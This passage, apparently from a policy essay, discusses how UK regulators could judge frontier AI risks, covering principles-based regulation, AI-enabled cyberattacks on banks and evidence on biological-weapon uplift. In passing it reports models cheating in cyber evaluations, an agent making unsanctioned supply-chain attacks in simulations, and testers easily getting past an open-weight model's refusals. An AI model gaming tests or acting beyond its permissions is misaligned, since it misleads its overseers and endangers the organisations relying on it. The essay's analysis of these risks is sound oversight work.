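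The FCA could let the agent run with a daily limit of £2,000 until the firm adds monitoring and a specialist repeats the attacks. It could also require new tests whenever the developer changes the model. The FCA could do both before establishing how easily people can manipulate the agent.

This remedy works because the firm can use a control outside the model to limit the money involved. A developer that claims its chatbot gives no serious help with a pathogen may have filters and account checks, but it has no equivalent of a daily cap to limit the harm. Its safety case depends almost entirely on claims that only specialists can check.

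### Rules or principles for frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues place rules and principles at two ends of a scale and recommend deciding separately how specific each requirement should be. A requirement should be specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. The need for legal certainty is a reason for more detail, and a conflict between firms' interests and the public's often is too, though close supervision can be an alternative. Legislators, regulators or standards bodies can fill in the detail, depending on who knows most, who can update the text quickly and whose interests match the public's.

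They apply this test to nine safety practices. The law could already list the kinds of information developers must report. Requirements for preventing misuse should stay general, because the best techniques keep changing. A standards body might set how well a model must resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round its safeguards) and let developers decide how to meet that standard.

Overall, they advise starting with principles, supervising developers closely and urgently building up regulators' capacity, then adding rules as good practice becomes clearer. Ritchie and colleagues, who include one of the same authors, also want a principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development.

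American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The military had developed the technology, so regulators knew more about it than the industry did and could start with rules. Schuett and colleagues point out that in AI, the industry knows more than the regulators.

They also list seven assumptions and accept that more rules might be better if any of them is wrong. Two of these look doubtful for sector regulators. One is that regulators find it much easier to judge a firm's safety practices than to specify them. This is true of the missing claim about monitoring, because noticing that it is missing is easier than designing an agent. It is less true of claim D, because someone who can judge whether 300 attacks were good enough could probably have designed the test.

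The other doubtful assumption is that firms can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator wants. OpenAI and Google can afford lawyers to interpret a principle, but a payments firm with 40 employees may prefer a specific rule, such as a £250 limit. Schuett and colleagues restrict their proposal to frontier developers and suggest a lighter approach for other companies. Their argument therefore supports principles much more strongly for frontier developers than for the firms that the FCA or HSE usually supervises.

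### How principles-based regulation fails

Black was writing about the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance before the FCA. She found that a principle can turn into a rule without anyone writing it down. The rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not specify what share of a company had to be offered to the public, but in practice the exchange wanted at least 10 per cent. Regular participants knew this, but newcomers might not. The same could happen if FCA staff privately came to regard 300 hostile messages as enough.

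Guidance can make a principle harder to interpret. The FSA explained its principle of treating customers fairly in so many speeches and papers that compliance officers searched each new speech for hints. Firms that are unsure what will satisfy a regulator also tend to be cautious, and Black thought it likely that consultants were leading them towards similar systems. With AI that could be dangerous, because firms that all buy the same test will all miss any weakness it fails to detect.

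Firms also have to be able to do their part. Black cites a PwC survey in which over 40 per cent of financial institutions admitted that their systems for operational risk, including compliance, were significantly less developed than those for market or credit risk. The people running those systems would probably have to write the safety cases. They may also start to treat a breach as one more business risk, weighing the cost of complying against the chance of a fine.

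Enforcement is difficult to get right because firms stop taking the principle seriously if the regulator punishes too little, and demand detailed rules to protect themselves if it punishes every mistake. Black concludes that the system can't work without trust between regulator and firm. The FCA can build that trust with a bank it meets every month, but it would be hard to do so with a foreign developer it never meets.

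Black does not think that detailed rules would cure most of these problems. In *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010), written after the financial crisis, she said that the approach's reputation had taken "a severe battering", but that detailed rules had not done much better.

### Enforcing a principle

British regulators have enforced broadly worded duties for decades, despite the common objection that nobody can enforce a word like "robust" because firms cannot know in advance what it requires. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The HSE can order improvements, stop dangerous work and prosecute, even if no rule mentions the particular machine. In court, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

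Traders at Citigroup in London built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They disrupted several markets but broke no specific rule, because no rule-maker had imagined the trade. In 2005 the UK's Financial Services Authority fined the bank £4 million and made it give up nearly £10 million in profit, solely for breaching two general principles, one on care and one on risk management.

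Those principles were legally binding, unlike the government's AI principles. The FCA and HSE can often find a binding duty that covers an unsafe AI system at a firm they supervise, but rarely one that covers the system's developer.

Firms also need fair warning of what a principle requires. When regulators made firms review years of badly sold pensions, the firms complained that the standard was being applied retrospectively. Black saw early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals against the FSA would expect the FSA to have told firms fairly precisely what it wanted. Publishing supervisory expectations helps, provided the regulator knows enough to write them and keeps them up to date.

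The regulator must also show what a competent firm would have done. The FSA could draw on its understanding of bond trading, and the HSE can draw on its long experience of workplace accidents. With AI agents, a safeguard that was good practice may be inadequate a few months later, so the regulator needs someone who can establish what was reasonable at the time.

The FSA also acted after the event, when it could see what the traders had done and make the bank hand over the profit. A regulator worried about biological weapons would have to use evidence from tests to enforce the principle before anyone misused the model.

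## Assessing cyber misuse

Bank supervisors who worry about hackers have an easier task, since they can at least make banks strengthen their defences. But deciding how much improvement to demand is hard. When a tester reports that a model has broken into a simulated network, a supervisor still has to make a chain of five judgements to work out whether real banks are in danger.

| Link | What the supervisor needs to know | Who can find out |
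|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do in tests? | UK AISI, the developer and other specialist testers |
| Access | Which attackers can use it, and with which safeguards? | Developers, UK AISI and the security services |
| Exposure | How easily could an attacker get into the banks and their suppliers? | The supervisor, with hired testers |
| Repair | How fast can banks fix a weakness once they know about it? | The supervisor, from the banks' own records |
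| Cost | What would a successful attack do to customers and other banks? | The supervisor |

A favourable finding on any one of capability, access, exposure, repair or cost reduces the risk. A model that can break into almost anything poses little threat to banks as long as only trusted defenders can use it, and a weakness does little harm if every bank fixes it before anyone can exploit it. A supervisor can judge exposure, repair and cost mostly by itself, but it depends on people who test models and track attackers to judge capability and access.

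### What the model can do

Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the company thought the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure the world's most important programs. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that no catastrophe followed its release.

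UK AISI, which tests models by agreement with their developers, examined Mythos Preview before its release and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The most demanding test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

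In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, where the April version had got stuck, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones twice in ten attempts according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and three times according to AISI's May figures.

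Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts are independent, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes and about 26 to 88 per cent for six. These intervals overlap so much that the two scores alone are weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their scores would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's success on the second network is better evidence that it had improved.

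For a supervisor, however, the exact rate matters less than it seems, because criminals can try again. Even at 7 per cent, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap, at roughly $85 for a full-length one with Claude Opus 4.6, by the institute's estimate.

The test's omissions matter more. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure how hard it would be to get in. The simulated company has no security team watching and lacks many of the usual defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

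Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. The institute capped the computing each attempt could use, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. On the institute's shorter tasks, which had a tighter cap, the newest models succeeded almost every time, so those tasks can no longer show how much better one model is than another. In July the institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to the list of posts on AISI's blog. A supervisor should therefore ask how a model completed a test as well as whether it did.

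A judgement about capability can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. UK AISI warns that the trend is a curve fitted to a few models and should not be treated as a forecast.

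In September the institute also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. A bank that gives such an agent access to its systems therefore has to consider what the agent might do on its own, as well as what criminals might do with it.

### Who can use it

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can choose its customers, watch for misuse and cut off access. Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) treats such restrictions as a way to gain time. Criminals may get round the safeguards or misuse a trusted customer's account, and someone may leak or steal the model.

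Open-weight models are a bigger problem because anyone can download them, and they can't be withdrawn afterwards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with older closed models. The better one, GLM-5.2, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The gap for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months.

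Safeguards hardly hindered the institute's testers. One of the two models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

A supervisor can use this gap to set a planning date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so with a gap of four to seven months, freely available models would reach similar capability between August and November. This estimate is rough at best. UK AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made, and a joint assessment with its American counterpart later in July found that Kimi K3, a newer model, still trailed the leading American closed models. But a bank may take years to replace an old computer system, so its supervisor can't wait for proof that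 criminals have the capability.

### How exposed the banks are

The UK authorities can measure a bank's exposure to cyberattacks without testing any AI model. Under the CBEST scheme, which the Bank of England started in 2014 and runs with the PRA and FCA, accredited testers carry out cyberattacks on a financial firm with its consent.

The regulator and the firm first agree which services to test, such as payments or access to accounts. A specialist company then studies who might want to attack the firm and how those attackers usually work. Testers use the same methods on the firm's live systems, within agreed limits. Only a small group at the firm knows about the exercise, so the test also shows whether the security staff notice an intruder and how they respond. The firm then plans how to fix the weaknesses the testers found, and its supervisors check that it fixes them.

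UK AISI's simulated attack tests a model against a network without defenders, whereas CBEST tests real defences, but traditionally against human attackers. CBEST results are still informative about AI, because if skilled people can break into a bank today, less skilled criminals could do the same with a model that gives them that ability.

According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, British regulators keep finding gaps in basic defences, particularly in how promptly firms install fixes and how well they control access to their systems. Supervisors can require banks to correct these gaps without taking a view on frontier AI.

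CBEST cannot show supervisors everything they need to know about exposure. The testers examine one firm at a time, whereas AI may let criminals attack many at once. A firm that passes may have faced testers less able than next year's criminals. Each exercise takes months, so a regulator cannot repeat it for every new model. Australia's financial regulators have a comparable scheme called CORIE, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo similar tests at least every three years. Even if AI progress slowed to half the rate that UK AISI estimated in February, the length of task that models can complete would double more than three times between EU tests held three years apart.

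Updating the imitation attackers is therefore at least as important as testing more often. The Bank is revising CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reported in July that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for both CBEST and STAR-FS, a related scheme. To write a realistic scenario, the Bank must know what the models can do and who has them, so even its measure of exposure will depend partly on tests run by others.

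### Time to exploit and time to repair

Once a weakness becomes public, the bank has to fix it before attackers use it. The bank has to check that the weakness is real, find out which of its systems have it, and obtain, test and install a fix without breaking anything. The attackers only have to find one system the bank has not yet fixed.

Suppose a bank learns of three serious weaknesses a year in the software that runs its payments. Attackers need 20 days to exploit each one and the bank needs 12 to repair it, so the bank always finishes first. Then AI helps researchers find 15 such weaknesses a year and helps attackers exploit each one in four days. These figures are illustrative.

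| | Before | With AI, same repair process | With AI, faster repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses a year | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Days until attackers can exploit one | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Days until the bank repairs it | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Exposed days per weakness | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Exposed days a year | 0 | 120 | 30 |

Although the bank has become no worse at repairs, it has gone from no exposed days to 120 a year, assuming the exposed periods do not overlap. Halving its repair time would remove 90 of those days. Suppose this would require £1.2 million a year for extra staff, and hurried fixes would cause further outages costing £600,000 a year. The total cost would then be £1.8 million a year.

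If a successful attack would cost £50 million, faster repair pays for itself once the chance of one on any exposed day is above 1 in 2,500. At that chance, removing 90 exposed days prevents an average loss of £1.8 million a year. Nobody can give the PRA a precise figure for the true chance, but it can ask a specialist the much easier question of whether the chance is clearly above 1 in 2,500, clearly below it, or too close to that figure to tell.

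Faster repair would be worth just as much to the bank if attackers needed only one day. The bank would then be exposed for 165 days with slow repairs and 75 with fast ones, so faster repair would still remove 90 days of exposure. The remaining 75 days would be a reason to spend more on detecting intruders and recovering from attacks. So would any weakness that attackers found first, because the bank can't start repairing something it does not know about.

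The PRA can get repair times from the bank's records and should ask for the slowest as well as the average. A bank that repairs most systems in six days may have one old system that takes 60, which would give an attacker more time to exploit it.

The volume of repairs is already rising. The Bank of England's July report cites Anthropic's count of 23,019 possible weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software by 22 May. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of these to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Someone has to check the possible weaknesses, even though many may turn out to be harmless.

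### What a successful attack would cost

The cost of an attack depends on what stops working, for how long, and how many firms depend on it. Financial supervisors know more about this than any AI laboratory. They can see which banks use the same supplier and which payments would fail if it went down.

In July the Bank set out three scenarios. In the mildest, defenders stay ahead, but banks have to install fixes constantly and come to depend on a few AI companies. In the second, the large banks cope, but an attack on a shared supplier or a telecoms network disrupts several firms at once. In the worst, attackers quickly get better models, the backlog of unfixed weaknesses grows, and disruption spreads through payments and trading. The Bank gave no probabilities, so the scenarios are more useful for deciding what to prepare for than for estimating how likely each one is.

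Financial regulators can estimate the damage a disruption would cause through stress tests, in which firms work out how they would cope with an imagined disruption and where it would spread. The 2026 exercise concerns a failure at a cloud computing provider, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page. The main difference from CBEST, which tests whether an intruder could get in, is that nobody attacks the firms' systems. Supervisors use the stress test to learn how a disruption would affect everyone else.

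Some preparations make sense under almost any view of AI. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in October that banks could no longer assume they would keep attackers out. She wanted them to plan for "bare metal" recovery, which means restoring essential services separately from the compromised systems. A bank that can do this within a day has less to lose from an attack, whatever model the attacker used.

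### The financial authorities' response in 2026

In a January report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee wanted stress tests designed around AI and clearer guidance from the FCA on how existing rules apply to AI.

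The industry already took cyberattacks seriously. In a Bank survey conducted before the newest models appeared, 82 per cent of respondents named them among the five biggest risks to the financial system. The committee complained that the authorities had not done enough about AI in particular.

Mythos Preview arrived less than three months later. UK AISI tested it early, so at least one part of government had first-hand knowledge of the model. It is less clear how the financial authorities first heard of it, because the chapter on frontier AI in the Bank's July report does not cover this. The Bank relied largely on UK AISI's published tests for the model's capabilities, and on figures from Anthropic and other companies for the number of weaknesses the model had found.

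On 15 May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They asked firms to act in five areas:

- Governance. Directors and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to oversee it, and should spend accordingly, including on systems that suppliers no longer support.
- Weaknesses. Firms should find, rank and repair them faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate.
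- Suppliers. Firms should know which outside software and services they depend on, and be ready to deal with many weaknesses in them at once.
- Protection. Firms should limit what an intruder could reach, and consider automated defences that work as fast as an AI attacker.
- Recovery. Firms should be able to respond to disruption and restore their services quickly.

The authorities added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The statement still signals how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules, according to *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. But the authorities gave no figure for how quickly a bank should make repairs, so a supervisor still has to judge each bank's process separately.

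In their statement, the authorities also made a stronger claim than the published tests support, describing the models' cyber capabilities as "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. The claim about speed has good support, since GPT-5.5 finished one of UK AISI's challenges in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. The broader claim is not well supported, because Mythos Preview had failed most of its attempts to attack a network with no defenders, though the authorities may have had confidential evidence. In its July report the Bank was more careful, explaining that success in these tests did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target.

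Other bodies added to the warnings. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where financial firms and the authorities jointly prepare for disruption, issued guidance for firms in June. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that these capabilities were developing over months rather than years. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 countries in August that the risks would cross national borders.

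In July the Bank also set up a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models share what they learn with the regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. This gives supervisors evidence that does not come from developers or UK AISI, because a bank that runs such a model on its own software can report how many real weaknesses it found and how long the repairs took. However, smaller firms without access to the models will contribute little of this evidence, and they often have the fewest security staff.

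By November the Bank and the FCA had also surveyed firms. Business Quarter reports that 88 per cent of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank announced that its 2027 stress test would include frontier AI, and scheduled an exercise for December on how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents. The Bank, PRA and FCA also opened a consultation on guidance on managing cyber risk. The guidance again explains existing requirements without adding rules.

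The Treasury Committee's criticism therefore looks partly out of date. The authorities issued their joint statement within six weeks of Anthropic's announcement, which is quick for three public bodies that had to agree on a text. The committee still has a point about stress testing, since the first test with a frontier AI scenario will come at least a year after it asked for one.

### What the regulators added

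Most of what the financial authorities told banks about the models came from other organisations. UK AISI supplied the test results and much of the basis for the Bank's assessment of open-weight models. The advice to get basic security right matched the NCSC's. Relaying this information is reasonable, because a supervisor that repeated the tests itself would waste scarce specialists' time. But a regulator should include the caveats when it relays a result, which the authorities failed to do in May.

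The Bank contributed an analysis of what the results meant for finance. Its most useful point was that a surge in newly discovered weaknesses could itself threaten the financial system, even if AI never became good enough to defeat strong defences. Banks and suppliers that rush to install far more fixes will make more mistakes, and some of those mistakes will interrupt payments. A tester who looks only at the model would probably miss this risk. The Bank also found that one attack through a shared supplier could disrupt many firms, though it noted that the International Monetary Fund had made a similar point.

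A regulator in another sector could copy this division of labour. Ofgem could take the same UK AISI test results and ask how long an electricity network needs to repair its control systems and what a day without power would cost. It could not simply copy the Bank's conclusions, because an energy company may have equipment that it can update only during a planned shutdown.

The Bank still lacks a reliable source of evidence about capability and access. Bailey has called for more extensive testing of models before and after release and better reporting of AI incidents, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst*. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that he said in November that the testing would require more international cooperation, especially with China.

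## Assessing biological misuse

A regulator assessing biological misuse has far less evidence than a bank supervisor assessing hacking, because biological attacks are rare. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 infected 22 people, killed five and cost over $200 million in decontamination, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. That case long predates chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how much a chatbot would help an attacker. It can also take years to establish how an outbreak began. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but investigators later mapped the victims and found that they had been downwind of a military plant.

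Some of the evidence is also secret, because testers cannot publish everything they learn about a model's dangerous knowledge without spreading that knowledge. A regulator may therefore see a conclusion without the results behind it unless some of its staff have security clearance. The harm usually starts outside the firms the regulator supervises, for example when someone at home asks a chatbot about a pathogen.

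### From intent to release

An attacker must complete five stages, and failure at any of them stops the attack. A regulator can therefore ask which stage a model makes easier and who in the UK monitors that stage.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | Who watches it in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The wish to cause mass harm | Police and security services |
| Knowledge | A plan that would work | Developers, through their safeguards. UK AISI tests models by agreement. |
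| Materials | An organism or the DNA to make one, and equipment | Home Office and police for listed pathogens, HSE for laboratories that must notify it, DNA suppliers if they choose to screen orders |
| Laboratory skill | The ability to carry out the plan | Nobody directly, though the HSE oversees many of the laboratories where people learn |
| Release | A way to expose people, animals or crops | UK Health Security Agency for human disease, Animal and Plant Health Agency for the rest |

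Ministers divide biological security work among departments. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a July progress report, names a lead for each of 15 intended outcomes. The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a government unit, leads on stopping anyone from acquiring biological weapons, and the UK Health Security Agency leads on disease surveillance. Neither the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) nor the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) leads on any of the outcomes.

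The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology led on responsible innovation, including synthetic DNA, until the government abolished the department. Laboratories order this DNA from commercial suppliers, who make it to specification. Screening an order means checking who the customer is and whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism.

Screening is voluntary in the UK. The government published guidance in October 2024, and in February 2026 the science minister, Lord Vallance, said officials were still monitoring how many suppliers and users followed it (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August ministers were considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. One option was to amend existing legislation to require suppliers to check that customers are legitimate and report suspicious orders.

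Suppliers of synthetic DNA currently have no specific duty to screen orders before posting them, although buyers may have legal duties once the DNA arrives. A survey on screening policy by DSIT and RAND Europe explains that users must comply with the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act when they handle synthetic DNA related to its listed pathogens.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

To judge a claim about uplift in biology, a regulator needs to know whom the testers compared, what task those people attempted and what help was available to those without the model. A model may help a beginner a great deal and a trained virologist almost not at all. The reverse may be true if only the virologist can tell when the model is wrong.

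Question tests are the easiest way to get evidence. The UK AI Security Institute gave biology questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38 per cent. Models passed that score in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60 per cent, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Testers can repeat such a test within days of a new model's release. But a high score does not show uplift, because the test does not compare people with and without the model. Also, experts write the questions, and a beginner might not know enough to ask them.

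In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge whether its advice is correct and hard to find elsewhere. Unlike with a fixed set of questions, they can follow up a worrying answer. However, a specialist may correct the model's mistakes automatically and so overestimate how much it would help a beginner. The result depends heavily on who the specialists are, and the details usually stay secret.

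Planning trials come closer to measuring uplift. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports UK AISI's finding that non-experts using a model were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. The institute has also shown that people can carry out model-written protocols in a real laboratory, and that the best models are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments.

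These are serious findings, but "feasible" means that a competent person could follow the plan, not necessarily that the person who wrote it could. The institute also reports from internal studies that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Before relying on that, a regulator should ask how many novices took part and how a similar group did without AI.

### A trial in a laboratory

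The best public evidence on what beginners can do comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off.

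The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff taught the participants safety and how to use a chatbot, but no biology. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

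Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, though chance could explain even that difference. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

Completion rates of 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without it do not prove that AI does not help. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it, but the work was much harder than they expected. They calculate that if AI had truly doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

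The team also pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it, and the estimated probability that it helps at all is about 86 per cent. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so the results call for some caution. A regulator also cannot estimate the uplift for the whole core sequence by multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. The estimated uplift for that sequence, from the same model, is about 1.3.

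The fivefold improvement in planning and the 1.4-fold improvement in the laboratory are compatible because they are for different stages. Together they suggest that much of the help a beginner gets with planning does not carry over to laboratory work.

The reason it is lost matters for predicting what newer models will do. One explanation is that beginners lack hands-on skill, which is hard to teach in text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits this explanation. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later read the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. If bad advice was much of the problem, a more accurate model could make a large difference.

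The models in the trial are already old. It began in June 2025 with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. The results came out in February 2026. Any trial this long will describe models that developers have since improved on, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

The participants also had some advantages over a real attacker, because they worked in a well-equipped laboratory and did not have to find materials or hide. But they could not study at home, and a determined attacker could take much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

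### What a ratio leaves out

Uplift is only one part of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people would attempt an attack over ten years, and that each attempt would independently have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI.

| Effect of AI | People who try | Each person's chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1.4-fold uplift | 50 | 1.4 in 1,000 | 7% |
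| 2.6-fold uplift | 50 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 12% |
| 1.4-fold uplift, and twice as many try | 100 | 1.4 in 1,000 | 13% |

In this example, a small uplift is about as dangerous as the largest uplift in the trial's interval if the chatbot also encourages more people to try. Laboratory trials cannot measure how many people a chatbot would encourage. The police and security services are better placed to judge that, and more testing by UK AISI would not replace their view.

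### Developers' thresholds

Developers have had to act before better trials were available. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against help with weapons because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic describes this as a precaution. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company's evidence included question tests, expert red-teaming and trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon.

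Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The company already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

Outsiders have reviewed some of this reasoning. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A separate group agreed in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But they thought the evaluation would be too shallow for stronger models, and urged Anthropic to arrange independent risk assessments and more tests with human participants. Their agreement makes Anthropic's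 decision more credible, but it is not the same as confirmation from a regulator's or UK AISI's own tests.

A regulator should also interpret "below CB-2" carefully, because a model below that threshold can still give substantial help with a known pathogen. The thresholds are set by one company, and another developer may set them differently. They describe a model's capabilities, not how well its safeguards work on a given day.

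Anthropic itself provided an example of the last problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's disclosure that its biological filters had been off for 133 million conversations on a system its contractors used. Anthropic used another of its models to review the human side of the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 that did not and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic found the gap, chose the review method and judged the result, and no UK sector regulator had a duty to check any of it.

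### Biological design tools

Biological design tools, as well as chatbots, matter when assessing biological misuse. The design tools are specialised models that learn from data such as genomes and protein structures, and scientists use them to design new molecules or sequences. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using two of these tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The viruses infect only bacteria, and such work could lead to new treatments.

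A biological design tool mostly helps people who already know what to ask for and can make and test the result. Regulators can therefore learn little about its risks from trials with beginners. The tool can also be fairly small, so a rule that applies only above a certain amount of training computation, like the EU's presumption of systemic risk, may not cover it.

These tools could also weaken screening. In October 2025 researchers reported that some AI-redesigned sequences got past the software that suppliers use to check orders, though only in computer tests and without evidence that the designs would have been dangerous. Screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared. A supplier that hasn't installed them would still have the flaw, so a regulator should ask whether the software is up to date as well as whether screening takes place.

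Companies will bring the MHRA medicines that AI design tools helped to create, so it has reason to learn how those tools work. Training data may be another point of control. The government has published guidance on protecting genomic data, and The Straits Times reported that ministers were considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and institutions that hold large collections of such data.

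### What a regulator could conclude

A regulator could defend three statements on this evidence. The best models answer many biological questions more accurately than specialists do. Models available in 2025 helped beginners plan, and probably helped them modestly in the laboratory. How much the 2026 models help a beginner in the laboratory is unknown.

A regulator could not defend the claim that current models are safe or the claim that they let anyone make a biological weapon. If it has to advise ministers, it should state the uncertainty and say in advance what would change its mind, so that bad news is harder to explain away. Examples would be a new laboratory trial with an interval wholly above 1, or a developer's announcement that a model had reached CB-2.

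Regulators can act to control materials and laboratories before they know how much a model helps an attacker. These controls are useful however large or small that help is, even if the attacker uses a model that anyone can download.

### Materials and laboratories

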